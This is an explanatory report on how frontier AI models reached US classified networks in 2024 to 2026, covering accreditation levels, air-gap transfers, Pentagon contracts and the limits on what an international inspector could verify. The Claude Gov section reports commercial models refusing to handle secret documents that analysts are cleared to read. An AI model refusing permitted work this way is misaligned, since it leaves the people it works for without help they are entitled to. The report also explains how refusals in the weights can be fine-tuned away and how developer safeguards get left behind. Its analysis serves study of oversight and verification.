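# Frontier AI models on classified government networks, 2024 to 2026, and what an international inspector could observe

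## Model weights, classified networks and the inspection question

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most people use these models over the internet, and the models run on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Since 2024 governments, chiefly that of the United States, have also run copies on classified networks, which are closed networks that carry secret and top-secret information. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology companies to put AI on such networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025, and "the Pentagon" covers both names here. Outsiders can see very little of what happens after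 a model is installed on a classified network.

### What the file is

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. After training, the weights stay fixed.

Running the finished model is called inference. The computer turns the user's question into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, layer by layer, and produces one fragment of a word, then repeats the process for the next fragment. Inference does not change the weights, so a secret that an analyst types into the model is not saved in the weights file, though it will be in the logs if the operator keeps them.

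Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, such as military manuals or intelligence reports. It can change the model's behaviour with a small fraction of the computation used in the original training. It produces either a new set of weights or a small add-on file that the software applies on top of the old one. Anyone with the weights and the right chips can do this without asking the developer, so the file running a year after delivery may differ from the one the developer supplied.

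The size of a model's weight file depends on how many weights the model has and how many bytes store each one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports 671 billion weights for its V3 model of December 2024, or about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion weights, or about a terabyte at the same precision. Either file fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the counts for their leading models, so any figure for the American models on classified networks is a guess, but they are probably about the same size or a few times larger. Running a model takes more hardware than storing it, because the chips have to hold the whole file in their fast memory. A one-terabyte model needs a server with about eight high-end AI chips.

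Neither a model's weights nor the software that runs them needs to contact the developer. This is easy to test with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because it keeps working when the network cable is unplugged. A closed-weight model is technically the same, but the developer keeps control over customers' use by giving the weights only to chosen hosts. Installing the model on a classified network gives up part of that control because the weights must be stored inside the network. The developer can encrypt them and tie the key to particular machines, but the chips still have to compute with the decrypted weights.

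Copying a model's weights to a classified network transfers only some of the developer's safeguards. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, the refusals are in the weights until someone fine-tunes them away. The filters, classifiers and monitoring that the developer runs on its own servers, together called the safety stack, are separate programs that work on the classified network only if someone installs them there.

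### Security levels

The US government sorts classified information into three main levels, which DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. The Pentagon also has its own scale for cloud services. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets security requirements for the Pentagon's information technology, grades each service by the most sensitive information it may hold. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) calls these grades impact levels and defines levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. DISA dropped levels 1 and 3 in an earlier revision, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk data and is not relevant here.

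Top-secret clouds come under the intelligence agencies' rules, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the current version in October 2024.

| Approval | Information | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information: not classified, but protected by law or policy | Strong virtual separation from other customers; host's staff must be US persons |
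| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government; US persons |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Dedicated, closed environment in an approved facility; US citizens only |
| ICD 503 authorization | Intelligence systems, including Top Secret | A government official decides system by system |

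In an ICD 503 authorization, a government employee called the authorizing official weighs the risk of one system in one setting and records whether it may operate, may operate with conditions, or may not operate. The same procedure covers Top Secret, Secret and unclassified systems, so a company's claim to have an ICD 503 authorization does not show how secret the network is. American agencies also accept such decisions from the other Five Eyes governments (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) for those governments' own systems. The directive makes no comparable provision for an international body.

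IL6 approval takes two steps. DISA first grants a provisional authorization to a particular cloud service, rather than to the company that sells it. Then the authorizing official of the Pentagon office that wants to use the service must accept the risk for the specific system. If a developer offers its model as an application on another company's approved cloud, the application needs a separate assessment. A provisional authorization alone shows that the Pentagon may use a service, but not that anyone there does.

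The Pentagon's May 2026 announcement also used the term "Impact Level 7", referring to "IL6 and IL7" environments without defining either. DISA's guide for cloud companies covers information only up to Secret, as does its companion for the government side, DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025); missions above Secret must follow other policies. In July 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was still describing the DISA scale as levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. ICD 503 has no IL7 either. Breaking Defense called IL7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, while The Washington Times (2026) wrote that levels 6 and 7 cover information up to Secret. Breaking Defense is probably right, since IL6 already covers Secret and a second level for the same material would be of little use. Either way, an outsider can look up most of what IL6 approval requires of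 a company, but not what IL7 approval requires.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chat platform for its general workforce, handles unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of Grok and ChatGPT on August 31, 2026, and put all three models at IL5. The War Department claimed over 1.3 million users in the platform's first five months. That figure appears in the same press release as the agreements for classified networks, but it does not measure classified use.

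### How a file crosses the air gap

An air gap separates a network from the internet and from other networks. Data still has to cross the gap, because software needs updates and analysts need fresh data, and it does so at a few controlled points. Sometimes a person carries a disk across. Otherwise the data passes through a cross-domain solution, which the Air Force Research Laboratory's explainer *Cross-Domain Solutions 101* defines as a mechanism for access or transfer between networks of different classification.

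For a new model, the ordinary sequence for any large software package would run roughly like this:

1. The developer packs the weights with the software that runs them and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes.
2. Staff on the unclassified side check the hash and scan the package for malicious code.
3. An official approves the crossing.
4. The package goes through the cross-domain device, or an authorized person copies it to a disk and carries it in.
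5. Staff on the classified side check the hash again, install the model and test it, and the authorizing official decides whether the changed system may operate.

Step 3 requires more than one approval when a device makes the transfer. Under the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015, amended 2017), a Pentagon-wide risk committee decides whether information may flow between the two networks. The device should come from an approved list, with exceptions only by formal procedure, and the local authorizing official must separately approve the system that contains it. Connections to top-secret intelligence networks follow the Director of National Intelligence's policy instead. A White House memorandum of January 2022 gave a national office authority over such devices, and CSIAC (2024), a Pentagon information centre, lists the memorandum among the governing documents.

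Updates go through the same process. The developer cannot push a new version to the classified copy the way it does to its public service, so the classified copy can lag behind the public version by as long as the approvals take.

Logs are harder to move than model weights because they must leave the classified network. A log of questions and answers is as secret as whatever the users typed, and many controls on removable media exist to stop this kind of export. A Pentagon security check reproduced in STIG Viewer's *V 245834* (2026) covers machines on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret information. It requires administrators to disable writing to removable media by default and the authorizing official to approve each person who may transfer data. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency appoints such people with its *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020).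 On it, the manager acknowledges that moving data from classified to unclassified systems raises the risk of compromise, and agrees to order it "only when absolutely necessary". An archived 2012 contractor rule on *trusted download*, which later rules may have replaced, required someone who knew the material to review printed output before release, or at least 20% of it when the output was large. Reviewing the chat logs of a few thousand analysts this way would take a lot of work, and a developer that wants to know how its model behaves on the classified network depends on the operator's willingness to do it.

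These approvals produce records, which may help an inspector more than the barrier hinders them. The *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks*, from the Defense Security Service (DCSA's predecessor), has contractors record who made a download and the computer's name and serial number. The *Request for Data Transfer/Removable Media Approval* (2011), from WHS, a Pentagon administrative office, has requesters give their name and whether they are military, civilian or contractor. The completed form is controlled information.

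### Classified clouds and stand-alone systems

The same model can be held in two very different places. One is a classified cloud region, a set of data centres that a vendor's own cleared staff run for the government. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes an example, Azure Government Secret, which has three regions more than 500 miles apart and a direct connection to SIPRNet. Its operators are cleared US citizens. DISA requires the whole installation, including its management systems, to be a closed environment, and expects it to be a close copy of the vendor's commercial cloud. The vendor must give its customer a list of everywhere the data could be at any time. Its staff normally have no permission to view customer data, though DISA acknowledges that their duties could give them the opportunity. The Pentagon can also hold the encryption keys, which lets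 it erase data by destroying a key, without the vendor learning what the data was.

The other place is a stand-alone system with no outside connection, such as a server in a locked room on a base or a computer in a vehicle. The operator owns the hardware, keeps the only logs and carries in every update by hand. A frontier-sized model needs at least a large server, so a vehicle would more likely carry a smaller model.

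DISA's distinction between on-premises and off-premises clouds differs from the one that matters for inspection, which is whether the machine has a connection and whether anyone from outside the government works on it. An on-premises cloud, for example, may be a vendor's equipment in a shipping container next to a military data centre and on its network. A cloud region stays where it is, and company employees know what they installed there, whereas a stand-alone server can be moved overnight. If the operator copied the weights onto that server from a machine already inside, the developer may not know that it exists.

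### Who holds what

A typical deployment involves four parties. The developer trains the model and holds the original weights. The cloud host owns or runs the machines. The integrator is a contractor that builds the model into the software people use. For example, Anthropic's model Claude reached classified networks as part of the Maven toolkit made by the data-analysis company Palantir, according to Breaking Defense. The government operator, which DISA calls the "mission owner", decides what the system is for and who may use it. Under DISA's rules, the operator's data, including the logs it creates, belong to the government unless a contract provides otherwise.

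One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, develops models and runs a cloud. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, separated "the proprietary model companies" from "the infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS" when he described the May 2026 agreements, and he grouped open-source suppliers separately. Each party sees a different part of the deployment. The developer may know which version it shipped but nothing about its use, and the host may see that machines are running without knowing what users ask the model.

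No international agency has a right to inspect frontier AI models on classified networks today, and the published rules strongly disfavor foreign access. DISA requires the Pentagon's data to stay under exclusive US legal jurisdiction, expressly to protect it from foreign persons and governments, and allows only US citizens to staff a Secret cloud. If states nevertheless created an agency with the right to verify rules on frontier AI, could it establish that a given model is on a given network, that the running copy is the one the developer delivered, and what people use it for? How much of that could it learn without seeing the secrets the network is meant to protect?

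## Company announcements and security accreditations

Most of the public evidence about closed-weight models on classified networks comes from the companies that sell them. The table lists the main American announcements in order, with the status that the companies or the Pentagon claimed at the time in the last column.

| Date | Model | Host | Level | Claimed status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4 | Microsoft's top-secret cloud | Top Secret | Live, awaiting accreditation |
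| June 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet | AWS marketplace for intelligence agencies | Not given | Available |
| November 2024 | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Palantir's platform on AWS | IL6 | Available |
| January 2025 | Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o | Microsoft's top-secret cloud | ICD 503 | Authorized |
| April 2025 | Azure OpenAI | Microsoft's secret cloud | IL6 | Authorized since February |
| June 2025 | Claude Gov | Not given | "Highest level" of national security | Already deployed |
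| May 2026 | Not given | Eight companies | IL6 and "IL7" | Agreements to deploy |

### GPT-4 on an isolated cloud

On May 7, 2024, Microsoft disclosed that it had put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on a top-secret cloud with no connection to the internet. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024), a Bloomberg report, gives the launch date as May 2. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, told Manson that this was the first major language model to run fully apart from the internet. Microsoft had worked on the system for 18 months and had overhauled an AI supercomputer in Iowa for the project. None of the later American announcements includes a location.

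GPT-4 was running on a top-secret cloud before anyone had approved it for ordinary work. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reported that the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it, and that Chappell declined to predict a date because the government controls that process. FedScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* later described the 2024 installation as one for testing. An inspector relying on a list of accredited services would therefore have missed this frontier model for more than eight months.

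Press accounts disagreed about whether customers could change the model. Chappell told Bloomberg that it was static, meaning it could read files without learning from them, so secrets would not end up in the weights. Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024) reported that users could not train it on new data because of the air gap. But Chappell told DefenseScoop that customers "can fine tune it". His two statements are compatible if "static" means only that the model does not learn during inference, and fine-tuning is a separate job that customers choose to run. Nextgov/FCW's explanation is probably wrong, because an air gap does not prevent fine-tuning when the weights, data and chips are all on the same side of it.

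### Claude through AWS and Palantir

In June 2024 Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, then the two smaller models in the family, were available in the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community, where agencies find and buy software that runs on Amazon's cloud. AWS had extended the marketplace to its air-gapped Secret region in January 2024, with 170 products from 30 vendors. *Buying and Selling Software and Services for the Classified Cloud Environment*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft, also lists a Top Secret region. According to AWS, sellers must ensure that their software makes no calls to the public internet, so a model sold there has to run without contacting its developer.

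Anthropic did not say in which of these regions agencies could get Claude. The catalogue entry is also weak evidence of use, because a listed product may have no buyers. It does show that Anthropic had agreed by mid-2024 to supply the models for intelligence work.

In a joint release with Anthropic and AWS on November 7, 2024, Palantir said that the Claude 3 and 3.5 models had become accessible within its AI Platform earlier that month. Analysts work in Palantir's platform, and Amazon SageMaker, a service for running machine-learning models, helps connect Claude to it. All of this runs in Palantir's own IL6 environment, which AWS supports. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* repeated this account from the release, so it adds little independent confirmation.

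In its press release, Palantir described SageMaker and its own IL6 environment as accredited, but did not claim that DISA had accredited Claude. Under DISA's rules, a service that runs on another company's cloud inherits that cloud's security strengths and weaknesses. The company with the Pentagon contract is responsible for the whole chain and must disclose the other companies' cloud services it depends on. If one of those services lacks an authorization, the assessor examines it as part of the main service, but it does not receive its own authorization. DISA's files should therefore show which cloud services Palantir's environment runs on, but only the press release is public.

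### Azure OpenAI at Top Secret and Secret

On January 16, 2025, Microsoft announced that 26 more products in its top-secret cloud had received authorization under ICD 503. One was Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) gives GPT-4o as an example of the models on offer. FedScoop explained that the authorization would allow the wider use that the 2024 installation had lacked. Chappell had described the model in that first installation as GPT-4, which GPT-4o had since succeeded.

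Microsoft also told customers that prompts, answers and training data would stay inside the top-secret cloud, and that OpenAI would not have access to them. Microsoft said it would use customers' data to fine-tune a model only if they opted in. The 26 products authorized in January included a service for using OpenAI's models and Azure Machine Learning, which lets customers train and run open-source models or bring in their own language models.

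Approval for Secret work followed within weeks, but Microsoft did not announce it for about ten weeks. Phillips (2025), a Microsoft vice president, wrote on April 16 in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* that DISA had granted the IL6 authorization in early February. Phillips also named Palantir as an early adopter of the service on both the secret and top-secret clouds, so Palantir was building on models from two competing developers. Washington Technology's *Microsoft's Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* repeated the February date and cited Microsoft's blog post for the authorization.

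### Claude Gov and the agreements of 2026

Anthropic announced a set of models built for national security customers in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), a post dated June 6, 2025. It said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using the models, and it limited access to people who work in classified environments. SiliconANGLE had reported the news a day earlier in *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025). Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said that the company had used customer feedback to build the models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

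Anthropic said its Claude Gov models perform better with intelligence documents, foreign languages and cybersecurity data, and "refuse less when engaging with classified information". An ordinary commercial model may decline to work with a document that looks like a leaked secret. This caution is sensible in public use but hinders analysts who have to read secret documents. Anthropic said that Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but the post contains no test results, no measure of how much less the models refuse, and no indication of whether they also refuse less for other kinds of request.

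An inspector who tested the public Claude could get a wrong idea of what the classified version will agree to do. If Anthropic changed the weights to make Claude Gov, a hash of a public Claude model would not match the file on the network, even if nobody had tampered with that file. The inspection agency would then need Anthropic to supply a reference copy or a hash of the government version.

The list of suppliers grew in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in February that xAI, the developer of Grok, had agreed to deploy its systems in some classified settings. OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement on the day that Anthropic's collapsed. The War Department's May release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, listed eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. It presented the agreements as current but deployment as still to come, stating that the companies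 "will provide resources to deploy" their products at IL6 and IL7. It gave no model names or dates. Some of the eight mainly provide hosting or make chips, so the number of companies is a poor guide to the number of models.

### Was Claude the first?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that the company was "the first frontier AI company to deploy our models" on the US government's classified networks (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). In a broader claim the same month, Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* called Claude, "by public accounts", the first large language model operating inside classified systems, and dated its arrival to the Palantir arrangement of late 2024.

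The Microsoft case contradicts the broader claim. GPT-4 was answering questions on a top-secret cloud in May 2024. That was six months before the Palantir announcement and before June 2024, when Anthropic says its own support for the military began, in a statement quoted by Deseret News (2026).

Amodei's claim is narrower because it covers only companies that deploy frontier models they developed themselves. Microsoft installed GPT-4, and Chappell described the project as Microsoft's. OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon came in 2026. Amodei is right on this reading, but Claude also reached classified users on other companies' systems, so the claim depends on what counts as deploying. If supplying a model through a host is enough, OpenAI has a reasonable case for having been first. If the developer must openly take part in the arrangement, as Anthropic did with AWS and Palantir, Anthropic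 was first as far as the public record shows.

The order also changes if the test is when each model was permitted to do live work. Palantir offered Claude in an accredited Secret environment in November 2024, and Azure OpenAI received its top-secret authorization in January 2025. GPT-4 was probably the first frontier model publicly known to be installed on a classified network, and Claude was probably the first publicly known to be available on one for approved work. An unannounced model could have come before either one.

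Scientific American also wrote that the tools of OpenAI, Google and xAI were not yet running inside the military's classified networks. Microsoft had announced the IL6 authorization for OpenAI's models ten months earlier. The article may have referred only to models that the developers supplied directly. Or the Pentagon may have had permission to use Azure OpenAI at that level but made little use of it, although Palantir's early adoption suggests at least some use. The authorizations don't show which explanation is right, because they would be the same in both cases.

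### Closed-weight models in other countries

Other governments have made similar purchases, with even less public detail, so the question of inspection is not purely American. Google offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, an air-gapped version of its cloud. The UK Ministry of Defence signed a contract for Google's sovereign cloud in September 2025, and NATO's communications agency chose the air-gapped product for a training and analysis centre that November. These contracts alone are not evidence that Gemini is running on either system, or that the data are classified. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer, that gives the services access to its models on infrastructure under French control. Mistral publishes the weights of some models and keeps others closed, so it is unclear from the agreement which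 kind the ministry runs.

### What an accreditation examines

Accreditation is the most formal evidence behind these announcements. For an IL6 authorization, a Pentagon component must first sponsor the service. The host must also have a federal contract for classified work, because the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) cannot clear its facility without one. DISA says a host cannot obtain IL6 authorization before a contract award unless its facility is already cleared through other work. An IL6 authorization for a commercial cloud therefore implies that the host was already working for the government, though possibly on something unrelated to AI.

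An accredited private assessor tests the service against a catalogue of security controls. The catalogue starts with FedRAMP High, the strictest standard set that federal agencies use for cloud services, and IL6 adds controls for national security systems and classified information. DISA and DCSA validate the assessor's report for an off-premises cloud, and DISA's authorizing official decides whether to authorize the service. Assessments recur every year, and DISA can revoke an authorization if the host stops complying. A company that plans a change of ownership must give six months' notice.

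These controls mostly concern who can reach the information and what happens to it:

- **Separation:** The assessor checks the dedicated infrastructure that IL6 requires, including the network, the storage and the software that divides one physical machine among several users.
- **Personnel:** Staff who run the service need an extensive background investigation and a clearance for the information they handle, according to Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, a guide from a security assessment firm.
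- **Logging:** Cloud systems must collect and store log records centrally, according to the Pentagon checks reproduced by STIG Viewer (2024). The aim is to keep evidence of what happened on a system from being lost or deleted.
- **Data handling:** The host has to follow rules on encryption, accidental leaks, the return of data when a contract ends and the disposal of old disks.

Top-secret systems go through the ICD 503 process, as do some Secret systems. AWS, for example, holds both IL6 and ICD 503 authorizations for a cloud that stores nothing above Secret.

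None of this tests the model. DISA's guide of January 2025 has long sections on networks, staff and encryption, but no heading for AI models. An assessor who follows it can establish whether an outsider could read the data or alter it without permission, but has no reason to ask whether the model's answers are accurate or which requests it refuses. If a host replaced ordinary Claude with a version that refuses less, the change would not weaken any of the protections above. The host might have to report it as a software change, but the report would probably concern the security of the package.

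Fine-tuning shows a limit of the controls, which are meant to protect the system's integrity. An intruder who altered the model's weights would breach that integrity, but an analyst with permission to fine-tune them would not, even though fine-tuning could change the model much more. DISA also divides responsibility between the host and the customer. On a platform where customers build their own applications, they are responsible for those applications, and an agency would probably also be responsible for a model it fine-tuned with Azure Machine Learning. The agency's own authorizing official would then have to consider the model, and Microsoft's authorization would stay the same.

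The customer's authorizing official has to consider the specific use of a system, but does so to judge what that use might do to the security of the information. An office that summarizes maintenance reports and one that prepares lists of targets could hold data of the same classification on the same cloud, and the risk to the data might look much the same. The Pentagon may examine the difference under its other procedures for reviewing weapons and testing AI, but a company that announces an IL6 authorization is making no claim about the results of those procedures.

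A commercial cloud's authorization does not cover a separate private copy of that cloud that the vendor builds on Pentagon premises. That copy needs its own approval, which a Defense Department component that owns the infrastructure can grant for its own use. An interim authority to test can let an on-premises service connect to a network before full approval. Companies have the least reason to publish anything in these cases, and DISA's guide does not require them to.

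### Copies, versions, users and tasks

An announced authorization is good evidence that a named service had permission to handle information up to a given level by a given date. Microsoft and Palantir would run a risk if they invented one, since DISA and their government customers could contradict them. An agency with access to DISA's catalogue of authorized services can also easily check an announcement there. The assessment papers would be even more useful. For services that only the Pentagon uses, DISA keeps those papers in the same catalogue, not in the wider one that federal agencies share.

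The announcements don't include the number of copies of each model. A cloud service may run a model on many servers at once and keep more copies in storage in case one fails. Microsoft has not said how many of its secret cloud's regions hold OpenAI's weights. The only location in the record is Iowa, given for a supercomputer that Microsoft was overhauling in 2024.

The announcements are vague about model versions. Palantir wrote of "the Claude 3 and 3.5 family", which includes several models of different sizes. Microsoft's authorization covered a service whose models can change, with GPT-4o as the example. Anthropic gave no version numbers for Claude Gov. An outsider cannot tell from these announcements whether an old model was still in use a year later, or whether a customer had fine-tuned it.

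The only figure for users of a classified deployment is Chappell's 2024 estimate that about 10,000 people could "theoretically" have access to GPT-4. It counts potential users before accreditation, and neither he nor Microsoft has published how many people went on to use the model. Anthropic later wrote in a post that Lawrence Livermore, a national laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, was making advanced AI available to more than 10,000 staff. This figure also measures access rather than use, and much of such a laboratory's work is unclassified.

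The companies' lists of tasks mostly describe what a customer might do. Microsoft suggested sorting through large amounts of data and finding weaknesses in code, and Anthropic suggested strategic planning, intelligence analysis and threat assessment. Anthropic later made stronger claims. It wrote that Palantir had integrated Claude into "mission workflows" on classified networks, and Amodei's 2026 statement listed operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. Amodei's claim may well be true, but he made it during a dispute in which it helped Anthropic to show how much the military relied on Claude. He also did not say how often anyone used the model for these tasks or what it contributed.

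## Pentagon contracts with AI developers

A security accreditation covers the system around a model, while the contract determines what the customer may do with the model, who may change it, and what the developer can do if it objects. Most of these contracts are secret, but in 2026 a lawsuit by the news site The Intercept and a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon revealed some of the terms.

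### The 2025 prototype agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced on July 14, 2025 that it had awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. OpenAI's award, which the Pentagon had already announced in June, was an "other transaction agreement", a type of deal that most federal procurement rules do not cover.

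The ceiling is a poor guide to the amount of work. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists OpenAI's agreement at up to $1,999,999, about a hundredth of the figure in the Pentagon's announcement. That amount may cover only the work the Pentagon had ordered so far. The database also shows that the agreement's end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027.

In 2025 OpenAI described the work as mostly administrative, such as health care for service members and analysis of procurement data, plus some cyber defence. It said every use had to comply with its usage policies, which set out what customers may do with its models, but eight months later it accepted a much wider standard for permitted uses.

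### The released pages

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages on the four agreements and their amendments. Many pages were heavily redacted. The Intercept reported on the documents in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

The readable terms mostly concern an exchange of knowledge. All four companies agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models, advise it on AI strategy, brief it on how the models perform and forecast the risks of future models. Their staff would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. In return, the Pentagon could give the companies test data for military uses and briefings on "operational missions and threats".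 The terms permit this exchange but do not prove that it took place. If it did, a developer could know a good deal about what the military wanted from a model without seeing any logs from a classified network.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objected to the risk forecasts. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that independent assessment would serve the public better.

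The agreements also provide for refining the models in areas including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, said that such close cooperation casts doubt on the limits the companies later claimed to have set. The pages support her point that the cooperation was close. The phrase "autonomous systems" is weaker evidence against those limits, because it can also mean unarmed drones, and a company could help with those while refusing to power a weapon that chooses its own targets.

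The government removed the descriptions of work it later added to the agreements, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Among the released contracts, only OpenAI's covers classified networks, in an amended version dated February 27, 2026. Under it, OpenAI engineers work inside the military to help government staff install and use the system. They can be sent to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world. The government blacked out all the text in the contract's "System Oversight" section.

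That section may well set out who can monitor the model's use, which is what an inspector would most want to know. The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

### The clause on refusals

One released version of OpenAI's contract, labelled "P00003", required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* found no description of the requests that the models were supposed to stop refusing.

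OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. But The Intercept had requested only executed contracts and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and the government had marked none of the released documents as a draft. In a separate document, signed by both parties on February 6, OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded P00003.

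The government changed its account of the document. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that it was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft, promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that it "was not the final version of that document" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman added that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, published in September 2026, repeated both denials and reported no resolution.

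The denials are probably right about the contract now in force, since both parties made them on the record while a lawsuit could still expose a false one. It is less clear what OpenAI accepted on February 6. The Pentagon's statement would be true even if an earlier version had contained the phrase and a later one had replaced it. OpenAI's denial is broader, and it is consistent with the February 6 signature only if there were two versions of P00003. The February 27 contract has a section under the same heading, on testing and refining Mission Models, but the government redacted all of its text. Releasing that section would settle most of the question.

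Khlaaf took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That goes further than the wording, since a developer can train a model to accept secret documents and leave its other refusals alone. But the definition doesn't limit the changes to accepting secret documents. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to rank targets for drone strikes, and a military customer might well want that refusal removed.

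### "Any lawful use"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set out the Pentagon's general position a month before that signature, in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, 2026. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the acquisition office 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

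Hegseth also told CDAO to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. A new board may waive any non-statutory requirement, and he listed authorizations to operate, testing and certification among the possible obstacles. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

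Meeting the Pentagon's thirty-day target would be a large change, since GPT-4's top-secret accreditation took more than eight months. The model on a classified network could then change several times a year, and an inspector's reference copy would go out of date just as often. Waivers could also leave fewer approval records for an inspector to read.

Negotiations with Anthropic broke down in February over the new standard. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* traces the dispute to the Pentagon's wish to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi reports that both exclusions were already in Anthropic's 2025 contract, though he relied on public and private sources and had not seen the contract's wording. Senator Elizabeth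 Warren, a critic of the Pentagon's AI policy, also described the limits as "previously agreed to" in a letter to Hegseth (Warren, 2026). If they are right, the Pentagon was trying to remove terms it had accepted the year before.

According to 3DTested, a technology site, the Pentagon argued that private companies cannot dictate how the government uses technology for national security, and that Anthropic's restrictions could endanger American lives. President Trump made a similar argument in June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He wrote that trust in the military comes from a chain of command and accountability that begins with the democratic process, and that forces need tools that will be available when they matter most. A commander also cannot safely plan around a tool that might refuse in the middle of an operation because a company interprets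 the word "surveillance" differently.

Anthropic answered that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that large-scale domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Amodei argued that the Constitution would probably allow the government to record all public conversations, and that AI could turn the recordings into a picture of the "attitude and loyalties" of many citizens. A promise to obey the law would not have met his objection, because he was worried about legal surveillance.

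The talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon failed over bulk commercial data on Americans, such as phone locations and web browsing, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of this data. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use it on the commercial data.

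Michael's account was that Anthropic had tried to cut the Pentagon off from "any *PUBLIC* database" and that this would hurt military readiness. The two sides may have been describing the same clause. Location data is public in the sense that anyone can buy it from a broker, but the people whose phones it came from would be unlikely to consider it public.

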